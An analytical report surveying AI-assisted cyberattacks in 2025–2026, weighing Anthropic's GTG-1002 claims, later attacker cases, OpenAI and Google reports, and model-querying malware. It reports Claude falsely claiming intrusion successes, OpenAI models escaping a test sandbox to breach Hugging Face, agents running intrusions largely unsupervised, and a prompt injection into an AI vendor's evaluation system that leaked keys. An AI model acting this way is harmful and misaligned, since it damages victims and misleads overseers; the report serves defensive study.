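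Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four, or about 13 percent of the targets. In some of the break-ins, the group obtained sensitive information. Anthropic told the newspaper that the group had not broken into any part of the US government, but would not comment on whether it had tried. There were signs that the group passed its access to other teams, so the spying may have continued after Claude's part was over.

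Claude frequently reported successes that had not happened. It claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude exaggerated its access, so people had to review its work. Anthropic called the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent that mistakes a bad password for a working one will base its next steps on that error, and may produce the repeated failed logins that a victim's security staff look for.

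### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic has described Claude's share of the work, its best-known figure, in several different ways. According to the full report, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps as opposed to choosing targets and approving progress. According to Anthropic's blog post of the same title, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, described the share in two more ways when he testified before Congress on 17 December. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he wrote in his prepared statement that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of "campaign tasks", and he said in his spoken statement that it automated the same share of the work that humans previously had to do.

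The last version is the most impressive but the least plausible, because intruders have used software to scan networks and crack passwords for decades. Many of the tasks Claude carried out already required little human work. The first version, a share of hands-on tasks, best fits the rest of Anthropic's account.

Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish the calculation. The times in its two worked examples suggest a lower share, roughly 3 to 5 percent of the total time, if the shortest times are paired with each other, and likewise the longest. Anthropic must therefore have counted more than the human reviews in these examples or used a unit other than time.

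Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. That would make Claude's share of the work ten elevenths, or 91 percent, which is close to Anthropic's range. Both figures come from the same company's investigation, so their agreement is little extra evidence for either.

None of these numbers seems to include building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. If the attacks took 1,000 hours of labour and Claude did 850 of them, another 500 hours of human work on the framework would lower Claude's share from 85 to 57 percent. That share would rise again with each new target, because the group could reuse the framework.

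Anthropic argues that the operation's speed proves that Claude acted autonomously. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The blog post originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it a day later.) A person could not have typed that fast, but an ordinary script could have, so the speed doesn't show that Claude chose the steps. The better evidence is Anthropic's description of Claude using what it found, for example by working out which stolen credentials opened which systems. Logs of those choices would have settled the matter, but Anthropic didn't publish any.

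Anthropic's blog post said that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". They decided whom to attack, when to move from scouting a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials and what data to keep. The full report often uses "campaign" for the attack on a single target. If the blog post does too, people would have made 120 to 180 of these decisions across 30 targets, had every attack run its full course.

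The attackers also corrected Claude. One example of human input Klein gave in The Wall Street Journal was asking Claude whether it was sure about a result that didn't look right. Such a question may not count as a critical decision, but it can stop an attack from going wrong.

### Doubts about the report

Outsiders could not check most of this. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that others can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report therefore gave defenders nothing to act on.

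A security specialist known as djnn complained that Anthropic's paper didn't even identify the attackers' tools or the kind of information they had stolen. The Stack, in *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, contrasted it with a report that the security company Volexity published that October, which included indicators for a suspected Chinese group that used language models. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information (*Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, 2025).

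Beaumont also said in a news story archived by the AI Incident Database that the attackers "aren't inventing something new", and he pointed out that security products could already detect their tools. This is a fair criticism of any claim that Claude created new kinds of attack, but it is weaker against the claim that Claude did the work of a team, because one person running familiar tools against many targets at once could still do much more damage than before.

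Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done just as well. At Brackwell, scripts could have run 1,500 of the agent's 1,800 commands. Without a similar breakdown for GTG-1002, outsiders can't tell whether the 80 to 90 percent was mostly Claude's own work or mostly that of the scanners it ran.

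Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic had an interest in the story because it advertised Claude's abilities and supported policies the company wanted. In his testimony, Graham asked Congress for government testing of models and limits on China's access to advanced chips. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta was releasing its own open-weight models.

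But much of the report was awkward for Anthropic. Its safeguards had failed to stop a hostile government's hackers from using Claude to break into several organisations, and Claude had repeatedly made things up while helping them. If Anthropic had invented the story to sell its product, it would probably have made the story more flattering.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

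Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found the choice strange for spies, who would normally want to stay hidden. She suggested to CyberScoop that they had wanted to be noticed, to send a message to the US government. They may also have found Claude Code better than the alternatives and expected to go undetected for longer.

### Replies and later evidence

Klein responded that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and other organisations with which it had agreements. Graham told Congress the same thing under oath a month later, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. This answers the complaint that Anthropic kept its evidence entirely to itself, but the public still can't tell whether those organisations found matching traces.

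Klein acknowledged to CyberScoop that the system still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic had not called it fully automatic. Claude returned its reconnaissance to a person before the next stage began. The committee's Republicans had called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in their announcement inviting Anthropic to testify, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That description is closer to Klein's account than Anthropic's phrase about an attack "largely executed without human intervention" is.

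Most of the evidence for Chinese state involvement is also private. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators generally worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are easy to imitate, but Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. China's foreign ministry responded that Anthropic was making accusations without evidence, the Washington Examiner reported in *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

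MITRE has since added the campaign to its public catalogue, where it attributes the attack to a "likely China nexus" group. MITRE evidently found Anthropic's account credible enough to include, but it added no evidence of its own. The data file behind the entry, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, lists 26 techniques and cites Anthropic's November report for every one. Anthropic's wording also became more careful, and in September 2026 it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

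Other people have got models to do this kind of work, which considerably weakens Tentler's objection. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied also adapted to what it found, though it had no confirmed break-ins. Neither example can confirm what happened at GTG-1002's targets.

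### Which claims hold up

A capable group probably used Claude as an agent to attack about 30 organisations and break into a few of them. Anthropic is the only source, but its staff repeated the account under oath, the account includes details that embarrass the company, and the technique clearly works when others use it. Confirmation from a victim would make the evidence much stronger, but Anthropic named none, so outsiders don't know whom to ask.

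The claim that Claude acted autonomously holds for carrying out the attacks, but much less for directing them. Claude probably ran most of the commands and replaced a good deal of human labour. People made most of the decisions that determined who was harmed and what they lost. Between those decisions, Claude seems to have chosen many of its own steps rather than just following a plan. But Anthropic's evidence does not show that Claude was the primary actor.

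Whether this was the first such attack depends on how much human direction the definition allows. Claude had already carried out every stage of the extortion campaign in August, if Klein's description at the time was accurate. GTG-1002 differed mainly because it ran many attacks in parallel with fewer interruptions.

Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that, because it was a well-resourced team that needed skilled people to build its framework and check Claude's claims. The August ransomware seller is better evidence, but only for writing malware. Inexperienced attackers in 2025 lacked the kind of ready-made framework that anyone could download by September 2026.

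## Developers' reports of cyberattacks in 2026

On 10 September 2026, ten months after its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic published a much larger collection of cases, covering activity it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacking chapter describes five attackers at length: suspected Russian spies, a Chinese-speaking espionage team, two sets of criminals and a lone hacktivist (a hacker with political aims). For most of them, Anthropic also published indicators of compromise, which critics had faulted the GTG-1002 report for leaving out. Other companies can now search their own logs for these indicators, but they still can't see what Claude did for the attackers.

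### Spying on Ukraine and its suppliers

Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name JackPoterz. The group targeted ministries, embassies, military bodies and think tanks, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in drone manufacturers.

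The group used AI at every stage. Claude gathered public information for lists of targets. Automated workflows then registered web addresses, set up servers, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Inside some networks, Claude ran commands, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine under an operator's direction. It also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose each target and revised the stored instructions to improve the workflows.

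Anthropic pays most attention to the agents that rewrote the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing a new detection, because the attackers then had to rebuild their tools by hand. Anthropic argues that a capable group can now rebuild its tools faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". The argument also applies mainly to detections that recognise a known file. A security team can notice a new device copying an entire mailbox without recognising the malware.

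The group stole emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military training institute. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the design, the suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. It took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa.

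CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) described a campaign that "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, so the number of break-ins may be much lower.

The group broke into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, where it tried to infect their phones and computers. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report supports the account of the hotel attacks, but Anthropic's records are the only evidence of what Claude contributed to them.

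### Stealing customer data in bulk

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The clusters had similar aims, but each used its own tools and methods.

A French-speaking member known as frkoo used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. A second system collected keys from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most of the confirmed breaches linked to frkoo began with passwords or keys that these two systems found. Scripts could download and search large numbers of apps long before there were AI agents.

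AI probably made more difference once the criminals had a working key. Operators gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets. The AI then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, and repeated this until it had finished. According to Anthropic, the operators often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. If so, they could hardly have chosen the individual steps, and the AI came closer to being the primary actor than Claude had in GTG-1002, where people approved each major stage.

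One affiliate broke into an online software company and extracted the data of about 200 of the company's business customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who has one may not need the password. Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all of the work.

The 2,100 sets apparently came from a single store of login sessions, so the number depends on how many sessions the store held and is a poor measure of how much work the agents did. It is a better measure of exposure, because a break-in at one supplier put dozens of other organisations at risk.

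In another case, an attacker stole data from thousands of organisations through a single software supplier. Claude helped the attacker understand the supplier's login systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, so its role seems to have been closer to an engineer's. This breach reached far more organisations than the one in which agents did nearly everything, which fits Anthropic's view that autonomy and severity are separate dimensions of an attack. The attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had robbed and extorted.

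Other victims included a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and an airline whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records. After attacking an energy company, the criminals claimed they could control the charging of electric cars in its customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't report that they did so.

In one intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. That is fast, but ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and it is unclear how much AI sped up this one without times for the same criminals' earlier break-ins.

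### A continuous search for flaws

The third group, GTG-10007, probably worked from Changsha in China. Its members used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. An agent took a program apart, read the code and guessed where it might be vulnerable. It then wrote an attack, tried it on a copy of the product in the group's laboratory, and revised the attack until it worked.

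This kind of work suits an unattended agent because it can discover many of its own mistakes by testing an attack in a laboratory on a copy of the product. Nobody at the targeted organisation sees the failed attempts. During GTG-1002, by contrast, Claude reported passwords that didn't work, and people had to check its claims.

One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, flaws unknown to the maker, in a month. Some of these may be misread crashes or flaws that are useless in practice. The evidence is stronger for several unknown flaws in a major security product, because the group confirmed them in its laboratory. The group also developed working attacks on several families of network equipment and tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organisations abroad. Anthropic doesn't identify any victim the group reached through the new flaws. But the group kept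 the attacks it developed and can still use them after Anthropic bans its accounts, at least until the makers fix the flaws.

The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company, gained enough access to change a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Claude divided reconnaissance and work inside networks among teams of agents. People did much of the development, read the results and joined in when an intrusion began.

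Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got the Southeast Asian records. It says the group's hands-on work targeted only victims inside China, so the records may have come from an automated workflow.

Anthropic says that two of the group's operators were students. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Some news coverage made the group sound smaller and less experienced than it was. CyberScoop's summary described two Chinese undergraduates running the search for flaws, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) also traced the operation to two students.

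### One person and 42 targets

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14. The hacktivist ran teams of AI agents that scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different models.

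The hacktivist gained access mainly through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, widely used software for running websites. Working with Claude, the hacktivist developed and debugged an attack on the flaw in a single session, then used the attack successfully on at least four sites. At a company that manages political campaigns, the agents copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Other stolen material included donor and member lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children.

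The hacktivist then built a search engine for exposing people affiliated with a political movement. It combined the newly stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, including national health identifiers, and let visitors to hidden websites look people up by name. Most of the data had leaked before, but somebody who wanted to harass a party member would previously have had to find and match records from several leaks.

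The hacktivist's case is the strongest evidence in the collection that AI can do the work of a team. The hacktivist chose a political enemy and decided to publish the data, but one person without AI would have struggled to attack 42 organisations in about a month while also building a searchable database. Anthropic doesn't establish how capable the hacktivist was without AI, so the case is weaker evidence that AI gave the hacktivist new skills than that it saved labour.

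### Stolen AI accounts

The hacktivist paid nothing for a month of this work because the whole campaign ran on stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use a model and identifies which customer to bill, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

Suppose Brackwell Freight's booking app uses Claude to answer questions about deliveries, and a programmer has left the company's API key inside the app. An attacker who finds the key can use Claude to scan other companies' networks at Brackwell's expense. Anthropic's records would show the scans coming from the account of a haulage firm that had previously used Claude for delivery questions. If Anthropic blocks the key, Brackwell's customers lose their booking assistant.

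A stolen key therefore gives attackers computing power and cover, and they can also sell it. Cheap computing matters more now that attackers use agents, since a team of agents working for days makes far more requests than a person asking a chatbot for a deceptive email. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack a non-profit they had already robbed. The hacktivist rotated through many keys, so losing one wouldn't have stopped the campaign.

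Criminals find many of these keys in public code, apps and websites where customers have exposed them by mistake. They also steal others directly. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold what it described as cheap access to Claude, but its customers' requests went to a different model. The software these customers installed stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

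Another Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale. The group then turned to the AI industry and planted malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used to evaluate software automatically. The system exposed the keys it held, including the vendor's keys for several companies' models.

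GTG-50020 switched its own agents to the vendor's keys and continued attacking both the vendor and unrelated targets. From the same servers, it then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating a method that had worked once and adapting it slightly to each target. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 30 the group broke into. The group most wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and more than a dozen attempts to reach one failed. Anthropic says that all the stolen keys came from its customers and that nobody broke into its own systems.

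Stolen access also weakens the evidence from developers' own records, because the account is in a victim's name and an attacker who switches between keys leaves only part of the operation under each one. The model may also be misidentified. GTG-50021's customers thought they were using Claude when they weren't. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. If so, an attacker who believed they were using one of those models could have been using Claude.

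### From conversation to unattended operation

According to Anthropic, AI use in these cases ranged from people asking Claude for help in a conversation to agents working for hours or days with little or no supervision.

| Degree of autonomy | What the AI did | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Helped write malware, tools for deceptive emails and surveillance software | Several, not listed by name |
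| Directed work | Ran commands in victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision | GTG-20006 |
| Minimal supervision | Scouted, attacked and robbed several victims in parallel | GTG-50014, GTG-50020, GTG-50029 |
| Scheduled work with no person involved | Collected documents, renewed stolen logins and copied files from victims' cloud storage | GTG-10007, GTG-20006 |

A group's place on this range depends on the task. GTG-20006 appears twice because its operators directed the break-ins but let some of the later copying run on a schedule. GTG-50020 kept a file for each target that specified what its agents should attack. It also ran a separate, freely available attack platform that looked for flaws and exploited them without supervision.

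GTG-10007's 13 scheduled agents collected material such as public American military documents, contract notices and social media posts, and a conventional program could have done much of that work.

Claude was mainly an operator for GTG-20006, in the terms used for Brackwell. For the three groups that supervised their agents minimally, AI may well have been the primary actor during parts of an attack, since the agents moved from reconnaissance to theft with few instructions. According to Anthropic, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

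### Does skill still separate states from criminals?

Anthropic concludes from these cases that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", and that states and criminals now differ mainly in intent. It believes campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

The hacktivist's case is the best evidence for this. One person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, whereas GTG-1002, a well-resourced group, broke into perhaps four of about 30. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a political party's website is usually easier to break into than a large technology company. But an investigator who saw 14 break-ins, a newly discovered flaw and a custom-built database might reasonably have suspected a government-backed team.

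But few of the other attackers were beginners. Midnight Blizzard was among the world's most capable hacking groups before it used Claude. ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 had already carried out major thefts, and one of the students in Changsha had trained at a security company. These cases mostly show experienced attackers getting more done with AI. To show that AI makes attackers more skilled, a report would need cases of people who had failed at this kind of attack without AI and then succeeded with it.

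Anthropic still used attackers' methods to help identify them. It linked GTG-20006 to Russia partly because JackPoterz's techniques and choice of targets resembled those of Russian state hackers. GTG-20006 and Frkoo also differed in how careful they were, though AI may have given them access to similar technical help. GTG-20006 stopped the WhatsApp accounts it took over from sending read receipts, so that victims wouldn't notice somebody else reading their messages. Frkoo exposed the address of one of their own servers and several passwords, and registered a web address that imitated the French national police for a shop selling stolen card details.

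None of the operations depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. The discovery of new flaws is consistent with this, because an attack on a new flaw can still work in a familiar way. The Next Web summed up the hacking chapter as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The lack of new techniques supports Anthropic's argument about labour more than the idea that criminals can now do everything a state can. The decisions people still made themselves, such as attacking a hotel's Wi-Fi supplier to reach Ukrainian officials, also require knowledge and patience.

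Anthropic also selected its most notable and novel cases, and a lone criminal whose attacks look like a state's is much more notable than one who asks Claude for malware and never gets it to work. Guru and colleagues' study for Anthropic (2026) covered 832 banned accounts from a partly overlapping year. Five groups chosen for being unusual can't show how common their abilities were among others who misused Claude.

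Anthropic's cases are therefore reason enough for investigators to stop treating a sophisticated attack as proof of a government's involvement. They don't show that skill no longer matters, and they don't rule out that AI helps already skilled attackers most.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published much less about hackers in 2026 than it had the year before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covered scams, influence operations and an attempt to gather information about Americans. The last came closest to hacking, though OpenAI didn't describe a break-in. Users probably in China asked ChatGPT about US officials, face-swapping software and the locations of federal buildings, and had it write emails that looked like attempts to win the recipients' trust.

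OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covered two influence operations and no hacking. The nine posts listed on OpenAI's *Security* page between 4 August and 30 September covered defence, the models' abilities, incidents during testing, and a campaign to copy OpenAI's models by training other models on their answers. None was a case report on hackers misusing the company's models.

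Hackers may still have been using OpenAI's models. Unit 42 found signs that the Chinese-speaking attacker with the DeepSeek agent had also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, says that malicious actors were using AI to scale up attacks, lower barriers to entry and become more sophisticated. That is close to Anthropic's position, but OpenAI didn't support it with comparable cases. It may have caught fewer serious hackers or chosen not to publish such cases.

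OpenAI and Anthropic published different findings on how attackers organise their work. In October 2025, OpenAI found hackers adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. In Anthropic's cases, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 did build workflows around AI. Both findings can be correct, because Anthropic's cases are later and were chosen for being unusual. OpenAI also said in its February report that attackers may use several models at different points in an operation, so either company may have seen only part of what a given group did.

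In July 2026, OpenAI models that were trying to solve a cybersecurity test got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. The incident was not misuse, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. It is good evidence that agents can carry out such an attack on a real company, but it doesn't show that criminals had agents this capable or could control them.

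OpenAI nevertheless treated the incident as a warning about attackers. In *The Defender's Window*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a glimpse of what a typical attacker would be able to do in the coming months, and wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind in hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the company's Astra model its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules, a model with this rating can, given suitable tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both statements concern what attackers might do with such models, unlike Anthropic's cases, which describe what attackers had already done with older ones.

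In late August, OpenAI and Anthropic joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations in signing an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026, citing Axios). The signatories predicted that these attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among those at risk. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products that defenders would need, so they had a commercial interest in the warning.

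Google also reports hacking with its Gemini models, but part of its evidence is malware that its investigators examined. This makes it possible to study some uses of AI without relying entirely on a developer's account of what its users did.

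## Evidence from malware samples and breached organisations

Investigators outside an AI company have to work from the traces attackers leave: malicious programs, entries in victims' logs and, surprisingly often, the attackers' own unprotected servers. Google can combine these traces with its own records of Gemini use because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. Such traces can confirm that an attack did damage, which a developer's records rarely can, but they are less useful for working out which decisions a model made.

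### Signs that an attacker used AI

Suppose investigators at Brackwell Freight find an unfamiliar program on the booking server. It contains the address of an AI service, a key for using it and a written request to a model. This is clear evidence that the program's author meant it to query a model, but it doesn't show that the program did so during the attack. The key may have expired beforehand, or the author may have switched that part of the program off.

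A record of the server contacting an AI company would prove much less, because Brackwell's booking app does that every day. A lack of such records wouldn't rule out AI, since the intruder may have run a model on their own computer or a victim's. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could see the prompts.

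Investigators sometimes recover prompts and agent instructions from servers that attackers left unprotected. In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io found three open folders on a server in Hong Kong, which showed an AI agent mapping the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance by itself (*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026)). Researchers at Cisco Talos studied another open server and concluded that the attacker was moving towards "semi-autonomous" use of AI to refine attacks, fix errors and write documentation (*UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations*).

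Instructions show what the attacker wanted an agent to do, but not whether it succeeded. The server that Talos studied also held a list of about 170,000 web addresses to target, which does not show how many were breached. Logs of the agent's work are better evidence, though agents also record successes that never happened, as Anthropic found with GTG-1002. Files that could only have come from a victim are stronger evidence than logs.

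The style of the code can also suggest that a model wrote it. Models tend to explain their code in detail, which an intruder writing for private use has little reason to do. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports that Microsoft noticed emoji and chatty comments in code from a group it calls Coral Sleet. However, an attacker can delete such comments, or may have copied them with code that an innocent programmer wrote using AI.

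The chance that a script with these comments came from AI also depends on how common AI-written attack code is. Suppose the comments appear in 80 percent of the scripts that AI writes and 10 percent of those that people write. If AI writes 5 of every 100 scripts, about 4 AI scripts and 9 or 10 human ones will have the comments, so only about 30 percent of scripts with these comments will come from AI. If AI writes half of all scripts, the figure rises to 89 percent.

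John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, now assumes that every attacker uses AI in some way, according to SiliconANGLE. If he is right, chatty comments in malware code are a fairly reliable sign of AI use, but investigators learn little from them beyond what they had already assumed. Investigators also can't tell from the comments whether AI did anything after writing the code.

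Speed is probably the easiest clue to misread when judging whether an attacker used an AI agent. The WannaCry worm acted faster than any person could type, and it didn't use AI. But a worm like that can't read an unexpected error message and write something new in response. If an intruder repeatedly does this within seconds, an agent is the most likely explanation, unless the attacker could have prepared the alternatives beforehand. A slow attack may also involve an agent, because an agent can wait for a person's approval or pause to avoid attention.

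### Malware that consults a model while it runs

Most malware contains all its instructions, so a security company that catches one copy can update its products to recognise the others. Malware that gets commands or code from a model can behave slightly differently on each computer. But it depends on an outside service, which may close the attacker's account.

In June 2025, Google found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malware program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that security products wouldn't recognise it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the program's author had disabled the part that would have replaced the old code with the new, and that the malware could not yet break into anything. In its report, the group also wrote that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", which was true of other programs but not of PROMPTFLUX.

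PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG, was working malware disguised as an image-generation program. In the background, it prompted an open-weight model for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the Russian state hackers who controlled it.

The hackers had already decided what PROMPTSTEAL would collect. The model only turned their fixed requests into commands, which a competent programmer could have written in advance. The model's role was therefore close to an assistant's, even though no person reviewed its commands before they ran on the victim's computer.

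PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, gives the model more control. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and the malware performs it. Screens differ from phone to phone, so a fixed script would often tap in the wrong place.

The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY and reported that the malware used Gemini to keep itself running on the phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined the malware and found that the main prompt did not specify the goal, and concluded that the developers probably had other uses in mind. This is evidence that PROMPTSPY could have other uses, but doesn't show that anyone used it for them. Some of its worst features don't need a model, such as an invisible overlay that covers the "Uninstall" button and makes it seem broken.

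| Malware | What it asks a model for | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code | None; unfinished when Google found it |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Commands for collecting information and documents | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Code for fetching and running more malware | Google described it as an experiment in February 2026 |
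| PROMPTSPY | The next tap or swipe on a phone | Google described its abilities but named no victims |

Attackers can also have a model write the code beforehand, so that their malware doesn't depend on an AI company while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group found two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in suspected Russian operations against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless filler code that made the harmful parts harder to spot. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. In CANFAIL, comments apparently written by the model marked the unused blocks of code, which made the filler easier to recognise.

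### The zero-day with an invented severity score

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day attack that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The attack bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computers, though an intruder would still have needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the attack.

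The attack was a short program with many explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a tidy, textbook layout. It also included a severity score that the model had apparently made up for the flaw. Security specialists use these scores to rank known flaws, so an unknown flaw would not normally have one. A criminal could have scored their own discovery, but had no obvious reason to.

Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the attack. The comments and the score are good evidence that AI helped write the attack, but much weaker evidence that it helped find the flaw, because a person who had found it could have asked a model to turn their notes into a program that looked much the same.

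Google's other argument rested on the type of flaw, an exception a programmer had written into the login process that contradicted the rest of it. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss contradictions in code that otherwise works. Language models are better at noticing them. But careful human reviewers find such flaws too, so AI's part in the discovery is plausible but not established.

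Google didn't believe that the criminals had used Gemini, and it didn't name another model. Anthropic's case against GTG-10007, the Chinese group that searched for flaws continuously, is stronger on this point because Anthropic had records of the search. Google had worded its finding carefully, but by September SiliconANGLE was calling the May zero-day the first "confirmed" case.

### A theft built and run in under six hours

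In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on an intrusion from the second quarter of that year in which an attacker built and launched a large theft of passwords and keys in less than six hours. The attacker, who probably wanted money, first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and there combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files into a team of agents.

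According to CyberInsider, the agents scanned for weaknesses, handled errors and changed internet addresses without constant human input. They collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The scans came from the first victim's systems, so they looked like legitimate traffic.

The six-hour figure leaves out the time the attacker spent writing the instruction files beforehand, and may also leave out the first break-in. Google considered the agents' speed and independence more important than their methods, which were familiar. A person had laid out the stages in advance, so the agents mainly carried them out, but they had considerable freedom when something went wrong.

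Google also found an unprotected server with a platform called Recon, which had sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets. CyberInsider describes this as a separate discovery, so the 23,800 secrets were not part of the six-hour theft. Neither number measures the damage that followed, because a stolen password may be out of date or may open a company's entire cloud system.

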